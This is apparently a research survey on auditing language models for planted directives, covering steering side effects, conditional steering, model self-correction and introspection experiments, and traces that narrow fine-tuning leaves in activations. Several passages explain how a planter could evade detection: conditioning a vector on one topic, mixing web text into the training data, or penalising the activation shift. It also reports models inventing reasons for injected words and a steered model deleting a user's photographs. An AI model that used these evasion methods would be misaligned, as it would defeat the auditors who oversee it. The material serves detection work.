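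Luo and colleagues then removed the parts of the vector that shifted attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. This cut the loss of performance on other tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect, which is good evidence that the shift was causing much of the damage. They steered the queries partly because doing so isolates this effect. Steering usually changes queries, keys and everything else at once, so the shift in attention may cause less of the harm in those cases.

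### Changes in manner as well as subject

Steering may also change a model's answers in ways that have no obvious connection with the vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured this with 67 behaviours, such as being thorough, taking the initiative or admitting uncertainty. Three open models were steered toward each behaviour that could be steered reliably, at strengths that kept the text coherent, and a separate model scored every answer for all 67. Steering one behaviour shifted another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical shift was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions rather than from adding just any vector.

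These common side effects tell an auditor little about what someone planted. About 64% of the variation in the effects followed one pattern, in which models either became more expansive, with more explanation and initiative, or became terser, so many different vectors would produce much the same change. Comparing vectors doesn't help much either, because the effects between behaviours are often asymmetric. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers admit more uncertainty, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering toward one behaviour affected another.

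### Why a prompt does less damage

An instruction in the system prompt to mention the canal also puts the canal into unrelated answers, but it usually degrades them less than steering does. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared how prompting and steering change a model's activations. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and ran the same replies through it again without the instruction. The difference in activations showed the instruction's effect at each token. The effect was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally at every token.

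Heyman and Vandeputte then trained steering methods to imitate the prompt by setting the strength separately for each token. When they steered one layer of a small Llama model and held coherence at 80 out of 100, the average score for the intended trait was 91 with varying strength and 79 with constant strength. When they steered every layer, constant strength did as well as varying strength, at about 99. Steering the right tokens is therefore only part of the explanation. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of constant steering to the tokens where it belongs.

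Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods on 15 measures is the broadest so far. They found no steering method that expressed a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. The table gives some of their results for Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of the two models they tested. Both scores range from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the same model without any intervention. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

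| Method | Gain in concept (English) | Loss of relevance (English) | Loss of relevance (other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Steering trained to imitate prompts (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

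In English, ordinary steering lowered relevance by about 0.84 points for each point of concept gained, compared with about 0.12 for the tailored prompt. The fixed template lowered it by about 0.40, slightly more than the best steering method, so the wording of a prompt matters a great deal. Asking questions in another language might also help an auditor, because relevance usually fell further than in English while the concept appeared about as strongly.

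In all these comparisons, the prompts asked for the concept in every answer. The results show that a model can follow such an instruction gracefully, but not what happens when a prompt confines a directive to one subject. Such a prompt has an advantage over a plain steering vector because it can state a condition. Someone planting a directive can write "favour the canal when users ask about the referendum", and nothing in that instruction would lead a model that follows instructions well to mention canals when a user asks about cooking.

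Off-topic remarks are therefore a poor test for prompt tampering. They will reveal a directive that tells the model to raise the subject everywhere, or one that is clumsily written, as may have happened with Grok. A well-written directive could leave unrelated answers relevant and fluent, so normal answers are weak evidence that the prompt is clean. Reading the live prompt is much more reliable for anyone who has access to it.

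Prompts can still crowd out a user's question. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, describe an instruction and a question as competing sets of rules, with attention deciding how much weight each rule gets. Adding an amount $B$ to the instruction's attention scores multiplies its weight by $e^B$. If one relevant rule comes from the instruction and four come from the question, each starts with a fifth of the total. With $B = 3$, the instruction's share becomes

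$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 4} \approx 83\%$$

and the whole question is left with 17%. The model then follows the instruction at the expense of details it needs for the answer. Guardieiro and colleagues changed the attention scores directly, so it is uncertain whether emphatic wording in a planted prompt would have the same effect. The case that prompts are gentler isn't entirely one-sided, either. In a few preliminary tests on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompts had about as many off-target effects as steering.

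### Steering only some inputs

A planter can give a steering vector a condition too. The usual methods, as *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out, treat every input as if it needed correcting. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch:

$$h \leftarrow h + f(h, c)\,\alpha v$$

The second vector, $c$, represents a type of input, such as harmful requests. The function $f$ measures how closely the activations line up with $c$ and returns 1 or 0 depending on whether the result is above or below a threshold. When $f$ returns 0, the model runs as it would without steering.

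Lee and colleagues tried this with a vector that makes models refuse requests. Without the switch, a small Qwen model refused even to name two countries that use the euro, but it answered once the switch was added. Compared with the unsteered model, the version with the switch refused 90.7% of harmful requests, up from 45.8%, and 2.2% of harmless ones (11 of 500 prompts), up from zero. Two other models showed similar results. Refusing is a behaviour and not a subject, but the equation works with any vector. Someone could pair a canal vector with a condition vector for questions about the referendum, and the lentil cook would probably never hear about the canal. Intrusion thus comes from applying a vector to every prompt, and a planter can avoid most of it.

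*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) is more selective still, because it also limits which numbers in each activation are changed. It leaves a number alone if that number carries no reliable information about the concept, or if its value already looks more like the desired behaviour. Fereidouni and colleagues used this method to steer models away from seven everyday concepts, including football and clouds. In Gemma-3 4B, Lee and colleagues' switch alone reduced the concept's presence to 65% of its usual level. Adding the finer selection reduced it to 49%, with almost no difference in perplexity on ordinary text. These were tests of removing a concept, and inserting one without side effects may be harder.

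The switch makes mistakes that an auditor could look for. Lee and colleagues found that restricting a model to one type of request worked better when that type was clearly distinct from the others. It worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which overlap more with other subjects. A canal vector meant for questions about the referendum would probably affect answers about local elections or public works far more often than answers about recipes. Text that the model itself has written can also meet the condition, and in Lee and colleagues' method the vector then stays on for the rest of the reply. A long conversation that drifts toward local politics could therefore activate a vector that the user's first question did not.

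## Does a model notice when it has been pushed off topic?

A model occasionally notices that it has been pushed off topic. Some steered models stop partway through an off-topic answer and return to the question, and some report interference when a researcher asks about it. Either response could help an auditor who doesn't know what subject to look for. But models rarely interrupt themselves, and when they do, they seem to be reacting mostly to off-topic text that the auditor could read too. The reports vary greatly with the model and the wording of the question.

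### Interruptions under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five open models 38 "explain how" prompts and similar questions about everyday tasks, such as folding a fitted sheet or calculating compound interest. They steered each model toward a feature unrelated to the question while it answered. They set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split answers at any explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt separately.

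In one published transcript, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward lists of body positions. The model began by saying that the method depends on the position of the body. It told the user to stand with their feet together, lean forward with their eyes closed and count how many times they felt a "zap". After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and explained probability in the usual way. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which is from optics.

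Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt scored higher than the first. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in under 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. Llama-3.3-70B was by far the largest of the five, but it also differed from some of the others in architecture and training, so the experiment can't show that size caused its higher rates.

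### What a restart would be worth to an auditor

On these figures, using restarts to detect steering would give few false alarms but miss most steered answers. Each model contributed at most about 2,500 of the unsteered trials, and zero restarts in 2,500 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%. A restart would then be at least 60 times as likely in a steered answer as in an unsteered one. The absence of a restart would be very weak evidence that an answer was unsteered, because 92.6% of steered answers had none.

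An auditor could ask more questions. If every steered answer had an independent 7.4% chance of a restart, the chance of seeing at least one in 39 answers would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.074)^{39} \approx 95\%$$

But the 7.4% is an average over many features, and an auditor would face a single vector. If the model resisted that vector poorly, 39 answers might be no more useful than one.

The strength of the steering is a bigger problem. McKenzie and colleagues chose a level at which most first attempts were badly derailed, and a reader can see that something is wrong with advice to count zaps without an apology from the model. When they varied the strength, successful restarts were most common slightly below that level and rarer at both higher and lower strengths. They also left out abstract features, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. A weak vector for a political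 attitude would therefore probably cause fewer restarts than a strong one for body positions, although an auditor would need them more.

The absence of false alarms may not carry over to other models. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, models trained to reason at length often correct themselves in ordinary work. Searching their output for "wait, that's not right" would turn up many self-corrections unrelated to tampering.

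Llama restarted much more often, in 31.7% of steered answers, when the prompt included an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Assuming again that answers are independent, an auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one restart in eight steered answers. But the 7,892 clean trials didn't include this instruction, so an auditor who used it would need to measure the false alarms again.

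### A reaction to its own text

A restart might mean that the model had detected the interference with its activations, or only that it had read what it had written. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of Llama's off-topic answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own reply. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening. With steering left on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

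Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering interferes with good corrections. This makes restarts weaker evidence of tampering. In an ordinary conversation, the off-topic text could come from tampering or be an innocent digression, and the restart adds little evidence beyond the text itself. Restart phrases may be most useful as search terms in logs that are too long to read.

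The recovery after the restart is harder to explain by text alone. For 447 successful corrections, McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant Llama's continuation was, with steering on throughout. The continuation averaged 8.7 without any helpful text before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text thus accounts for roughly half of the recovery. The rest could come from some internal resistance to the vector, or a correction may be better context than a generic passage on the right subject.

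An ablation experiment, in which researchers switch off part of a model to see what changes, gives some evidence that features inside the model contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues compared Llama's activations on questions paired with their own answers and on questions paired with answers to other questions. They used the comparison to pick out 26 features, then set those features to zero during steering. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity reduced neither rate.

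These features therefore contribute to restarts, but about three quarters of the restarts still happened without them. They also don't cleanly detect off-topic answers, since roughly half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. On 20 new questions, switching off all 26 features reduced successful restarts from about 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238, which could easily be chance.

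### When self-correction hides the evidence

Self-correction also leaves less off-topic text for an outside auditor to find. Suppose a steered model begins a lentil recipe, drifts into the history of the northern canal, then stops, apologizes and returns to the lentils. Without the correction, the canal might have filled the rest of the reply. If the model restarts within its reply, the digression and apology remain visible, but if it drafts its answers in reasoning that users can't see, they might receive only the corrected version.

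A model can also return to the question without comment, which is even harder to detect. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count these silent recoveries with a second automated judge, but the judge was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to the answers it had rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery.

Models restarted successfully in 3.8% of steered answers, so these restarts remove little evidence of tampering. But an instruction to get back on track raised that share to 14.8%. An operator might add such an instruction for ordinary reasons, and someone who planted a directive might add it to make the steering less conspicuous.

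After a correction, the activations return to normal less completely than the text does. During the off-topic part of corrected answers, the 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active as in normal answers, and they were still 2.1 times as active after the correction. An auditor with access to the activations might therefore find a trace in a passage that reads normally.

### Asking whether someone has planted a thought

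An auditor could also ask the model. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a steering vector for one of 50 randomly chosen words. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. The model therefore could not have detected the injection by reading its own off-topic text, which is the explanation for most restarts.

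At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the public Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. To check whether the vectors made the model more inclined to say yes to anything, Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.

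The explanation in the prompt helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had recognised what was happening, so an auditor would learn little from a yes to this vaguer question.

A steered model may even claim that it meant to bring up the planted subject. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it made up a reason for saying it. A cook who asks a steered chatbot why it mentioned the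 canal could get a confident explanation unrelated to the real cause.

### Replications and criticisms

Later experiments reproduced the basic result in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They suspected that later training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they also tested a version from which they had removed the direction responsible for refusals.

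| Experiment | Model | Reports with an injection | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, told about injection | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, asked about "anything unusual" | 42% | 20% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
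| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

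A model that correctly reports an injection often names the wrong concept. When Qwen3-235B made this mistake, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. An auditor therefore could not rely on such a report to identify the planted subject.

Some reports may reflect a tendency to say yes to questions in general. At one setting, the steered Qwen model also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It detected injections more often than that at the same setting, so the bias doesn't explain the whole result. The bias apparently is the whole explanation in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made the model no more inclined to say yes about an injected thought than about whether humans can breathe underwater.

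In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but used a prompt that repeatedly told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection and none of the controls. Even when models could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from a real injection.

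Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be responding to anything irregular, which is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection. This objection matters less to an auditor, who would want to know about either kind of interference. But their prompt was very heavy-handed, and models might well not report a single discreet line about a canal.

A stricter test addresses some of these criticisms. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model to identify the position. Three small models chose correctly in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same size didn't produce this result. However, the models also named a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection, and the test used only concepts that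 had worked well in earlier trials.

Other experiments found no useful self-reports. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and their answers distinguished altered runs from untouched ones no better than chance. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a vector associated with pain. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, although the injection affected its behaviour. Offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% under a sadness vector.

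Size may explain part of the disagreement, since the highest detection rates without special prompts or changes to the model came from very large models. Training and prompt wording evidently matter too, because Gemma 3 27B reported some injections, while the slightly larger Qwen2.5-32B reported almost none until Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed its prompt.

A model's activations often contain information that the model doesn't report. In Ferrara's second study, a simple classifier reading the activations distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Models can also learn to report steering. Singh and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a Qwen2.5-32B model to detect steering with a 95.5% detection rate and no false alarms. Without such training, a model's denial is very weak evidence that nobody is steering it. Models that conceal behaviour they learned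 in fine-tuning are a separate problem. An auditor with access to the activations would do better to examine them directly.

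## Does fine-tuning on one subject leave a trace on unrelated text?

Fine-tuning a model on one subject often leaves a trace on unrelated text, but the trace is much easier to find in the activations than in the words. The training can act like a weak steering vector, shifting the activations in much the same direction whatever the input. An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and the original can often work out the subject from this shift. The trace usually fades when the training data are more varied, so someone planting a directive carefully could probably weaken it.

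### Comparing two models on random text

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens. One of their model organisms had learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that gave false advice about baking cakes, such as heating the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. They ran this model and the original on the same 10,000 texts from a general corpus, few of which can have been about cakes. For each of the first five tokens, they recorded both models' activations at the middle layer and averaged the difference over all the texts:

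$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $j$ is the position of the token and $N$ is 10,000. The result is five vectors, one for each position.

Averaging matters because fine-tuning may change the activations differently for each text. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, a study of models that read images as well as text, write the change as

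$$h^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \mu + \nu(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every input and $\nu(x)$ varies with the input and averages to zero. Suppose $\mu$ is only a tenth as large as the typical variation in $\nu$ along the same direction. Nobody could see it in a single text. Over 10,000 independent texts, the variation in the average shrinks by a factor of 100, which leaves $\mu$ ten times larger than the remaining noise.

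Any subject that turns up at the opening tokens is also hard to attribute to the text, because by the second or third token of a random page, a model has processed almost nothing that could suggest cake. Later positions generally carried less information about the training, but the trace didn't disappear.

### Turning the difference into words

The average difference is a long list of numbers, so an auditor needs a way to translate it. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer. It applies the final normalisation step and then $W_U$, the matrix that turns activations into logits:

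$$p = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(\bar{\delta}_j)\right)$$

Softmax is the usual way to convert logits into probabilities, and the most probable tokens are the reading. This method is quick, but it skips half the model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a middle layer does not necessarily store a concept along the same direction as the last layer. They tried two newer lenses that estimate how a change in the middle would carry through the remaining layers. With these lenses, the Activation Difference Lens gave better readings for some hidden behaviours but not others.

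Patchscope uses the model itself to translate the average difference into words. The researcher writes a short prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends it with a question mark. The pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever it is given. The researcher then replaces the question mark's activation at the middle layer with a scaled copy of the average difference and records which tokens the model predicts. If the difference represents cakes, the predicted tokens should relate to cakes. Minder and colleagues used three such prompts with different words and kept only the tokens that appeared in the results of all three, which removed many words that came from the prompts.

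For the cake model built on Gemma 3 1B, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful", along with a Korean word for "you". Across the organisms, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training at the most informative position. A language model that knew the true subject judged relevance, so it may have counted too many tokens as relevant. But it found far fewer relevant tokens in readings of the models' ordinary average activations, so this bias can't explain the result.

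Adding the difference back to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector produces whole sentences. Minder and colleagues used the highest strength that kept the text coherent and gave the models 20 ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model responded with a "Cake Baking Method". An auditor can use steering to amplify a trace too weak to appear in a model's answers into an off-topic intrusion.

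The organism that preferred cats responded to the same request with a "cozy cat coffee". This is more surprising because its training data contained only number sequences, written by a model that liked cats. Patchscope still ranked "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top ten tokens, so the trace isn't just a list of the most common words in the training data.

### How much an investigator could work out

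Minder and colleagues' 33 organisms came from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one was the cat model. An investigator, usually GPT-5, received the tokens and the steered answers, and could ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions before describing the training.

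Another model graded each description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the investigator had roughly identified the subject. For the false-fact organisms, a 4 also required some of the specific claims, such as the oven temperature. Investigators without the readings saw ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Investigator | Information | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
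|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Activation readings | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Activation readings | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Chat only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The GPT-5 grades are averaged over five runs and the GPT-5 Chat grades come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little. But GPT-5 Chat, the weaker investigator, did much worse than GPT-5 when it could only chat and no worse when it had the readings, which suggests that the trace is easy to interpret. Chatting worked well only on the guessing-game organisms, whose replies openly revealed what they had been trained to do.

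Details were harder to recover than the subject. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls the Activation Difference Lens's output a vague, domain-level description. An auditor might learn that somebody had trained a model on canals but not what it was supposed to say about them.

An auditor may also lack the exact model that the fine-tuning started from. To simulate this, Minder and colleagues compared ten models fine-tuned on false facts with the pretrained base model, which had no chat training. The difference then included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts. The trace was weaker, but the investigator's grades did not change significantly. An older public version of a model may therefore be a good enough reference, at least when the narrow training came last.

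### Why the subject spreads to other text

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns features of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Every document in the cake set is about baking, so the model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time, instead of learning to detect when a text is about baking and adjusting its predictions only then. Training doesn't penalise this shortcut, because the set contains no texts on other subjects.

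If this is right, removing the shift should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test this, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation at every token:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\,T}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

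The matrix $P$ keeps the part of an activation that lies along the average difference, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. The edit replaces the first part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the difference pointed along the first. If the original model's activation were (2, 5) and the fine-tuned model's were (6, 4), the edited activation would be (2, 4).

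They measured the effect as a change in loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

$$\Delta = L(\text{after the replacement}) - L(\text{before it})$$

On the training documents, $\Delta$ was clearly positive for all three models, so the shift had been lowering the loss. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ was negative for the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been raising the loss, as the explanation predicts. For Gemma 3 1B it was slightly positive. But replacing other directions in Gemma raised the loss by a similar amount, probably because fine-tuning had moved its activations so far from the original model's that any mixture of the two was disruptive. The Gemma result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the explanation.

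Zeng and colleagues found similar harm in a model that a separate team had fine-tuned on biomedical images. It scored 0.347 on a general test of image understanding, compared with 0.550 for the original model. Subtracting 60% of the average shift at eight layers raised the score to 0.457, recovering 54% of the loss, but subtracting 120% reduced it to 0.030. Using the average shifts from models trained on other subjects lowered the score, and using random vectors did not reliably improve it. The same method recovered only 2% of the loss in a model that feeds images into the network differently, so a constant shift isn't always the cause.

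The cat model fits this explanation less easily. The obvious feature its training examples shared was that they were all numbers, yet the readings pointed to cats. The replacement test covered only models trained on false facts, so it doesn't show whether the same process produced both traces.

### What weakens the trace

If the trace comes from training on only one subject, adding other subjects should reduce it. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of web texts and documents, no investigator averaged above grade 2 in any setting. A grade of 2 means the investigator identified the rough subject, so some may still have done so occasionally.

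At the one-to-ten mixing ratio, Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace but also learned the false facts less well. Mixing reduced learning much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a planter could sometimes hide the trace with little loss of learning. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the models' belief in the false facts. A planter who uses only narrow data to instill a firmly held directive will therefore tend to leave a stronger trace.

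Training on harmful advice left a more durable trace. After Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated conversations, investigators with the readings still did better than the best one without them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained six similar models on data that was half ordinary chat because they worried that the traces would otherwise be artificially easy to detect. They then gave the activation differences to a language model they had trained to answer questions about activations. From the differences on an innocuous prompt, it identified risky finance as the subject of one model's training. On average, it did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens's own investigator.

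Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of broad training when they compared three chat models with their pretrained versions. The readings were generally no more relevant to chat than those from ordinary activations. The exception was one position in one Qwen model, which gave seven Chinese tokens with meanings such as "under the condition". They didn't have the companies' training data, so they couldn't tell whether these phrases were a trace of it.

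Three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food and satellite images fall between these extremes. Their training data were more varied than the cake documents, and Minder and colleagues found almost no trace in the tokens and a small trace in the steered text. Zeng and colleagues found a substantial shift in the activations of the same three models, about as large for a blank image as for the right one. Replacing half the training data with general examples barely reduced the shift.

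These results may be compatible, because Zeng and colleagues measured the size of the shift, while Minder and colleagues measured whether anyone could identify a subject from it. Varied training data might leave a large shift that doesn't correspond to a clear set of words. The inputs also differed. Zeng and colleagues changed the images but still asked questions about them, while Minder and colleagues used random text. An auditor who finds a large shift therefore knows that somebody trained the model further, but may not know the subject of that training.

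Someone who plants a directive can also deliberately reduce the trace. Zeng and colleagues added a penalty on the average shift to the training objective, which made the trace 20 to 64 times smaller. They intended the penalty to fix models that ignore their images, but it would work just as well for hiding tampering. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised backdoored models for departing from the original on ordinary inputs, and the planted subject fell far down the Activation Difference Lens's lists. Minder and colleagues had less success blocking the known directions during fine-tuning, and still found a substantial trace afterwards.

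### A detection tool or a warning about test models

Minder and colleagues present their results as a warning at least as much as a detection method. If narrowly trained organisms reveal their subject in the first few tokens of any text, an auditing method may pass a test on them by finding an artefact that a more realistic model wouldn't have. On this view, the 91% reflects how people build organisms more than how often an auditor would catch real tampering. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without removing the planted behaviour.

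How useful the method is for detection depends on how people tamper with models. Someone who downloads an open model, trains it briefly on a few thousand documents about a canal and uploads the result has done almost exactly what Minder and colleagues did. The method could work well in this case because the narrow training comes last, the original model is public, and the person may not know that adding web text would help hide the subject. It is less promising when an employee slips a few canal documents into a company's main training run, where they would be mixed with all the other training data.

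Adding unrelated data takes little effort, so anyone who has read the research could probably use it to weaken the trace. Finding no trace is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has planted anything. A clear trace is informative, but it shows only what the training was about, not whether anyone authorised it. Other comparisons may still detect a trace when more unrelated data is mixed in. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens by comparing logits at every ratio they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data.

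### How often the subject reaches ordinary answers

An outside auditor can't tell from a trace in the activations how often a model will mention the subject it was fine-tuned on. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely, usually doesn't measure that rate either. Minder and colleagues, for example, measured the share of coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. If a model had been trained on bad medical advice, this measure would include a cruel answer about marriage whether or not it mentioned medicine, and would leave out a harmless remark about medicine.

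Bad behaviour learned on one subject can spread to others. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful material such as bad medical advice also gave harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and politics. An auditor searching those answers for stray medical terms might find none. In other cases, the attitude and the subject seem to spread together. The investigator that examined a model trained on risky financial advice concluded that it recommended extreme risks "even outside finance questions".

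Mixing ordinary chat into the fine-tuning data can suppress misaligned behaviour while leaving the trace. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on data that was half ordinary chat. Only one showed emergent misalignment, and the rest generally behaved well on unrelated questions. Minder and colleagues' mixed models still gave misaligned answers, which varied much more with the fine-tuning subject than with whether chat was mixed in. The two experiments used different base models, which may explain the disagreement.

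Other evidence suggests that mentions of the fine-tuning subject are often rare. The small models in *The Model Organism Lottery* seldom showed their quirks on general prompts. GPT-5 also failed to identify the subject of most model organisms after 50 questions, which would be unlikely if the models often brought it up. A weak, constant shift could produce this result, as weak steering does.

Incomplete prompts may reveal more about a model's fine-tuning than ordinary questions do. When Minder and colleagues asked the image models to "tell me about this image" without supplying an image, the original model typically refused, while the fine-tuned models often described one like those in their training data. The researchers did not count how often this happened. The prompt resembles the unfinished sentences that exposed DALL-E 2's hidden words.

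### Traits passed on through other words

The cat model acquired its preference through subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions, so an auditor who searched the training data for cats would have found nothing. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that the stage at which an audit could catch this depends on the kind of trait.

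In the main experiments, Madl trained a teacher to favour a single token, such as "seven". Madl then trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, excluding the probability of the favoured token. The student's probability of writing that token after a neutral prompt still rose, from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 in Pythia-410M, a small open model.

Related words carried the preference. A model computes the logit of token $v$ as

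$$\ell_v = w_v \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the activation at the last layer and $w_v$ is a fixed vector for that token. The vectors for "six", "seven", "eight" and "nine" are similar. When the student learned to make the other numbers more likely, its activations moved in a direction that raised "seven" too. Madl confirmed this by removing from the vector for "seven" the part it shared with its closest neighbours, after which the probability fell below 0.001. Removing the same number of random directions did nothing.

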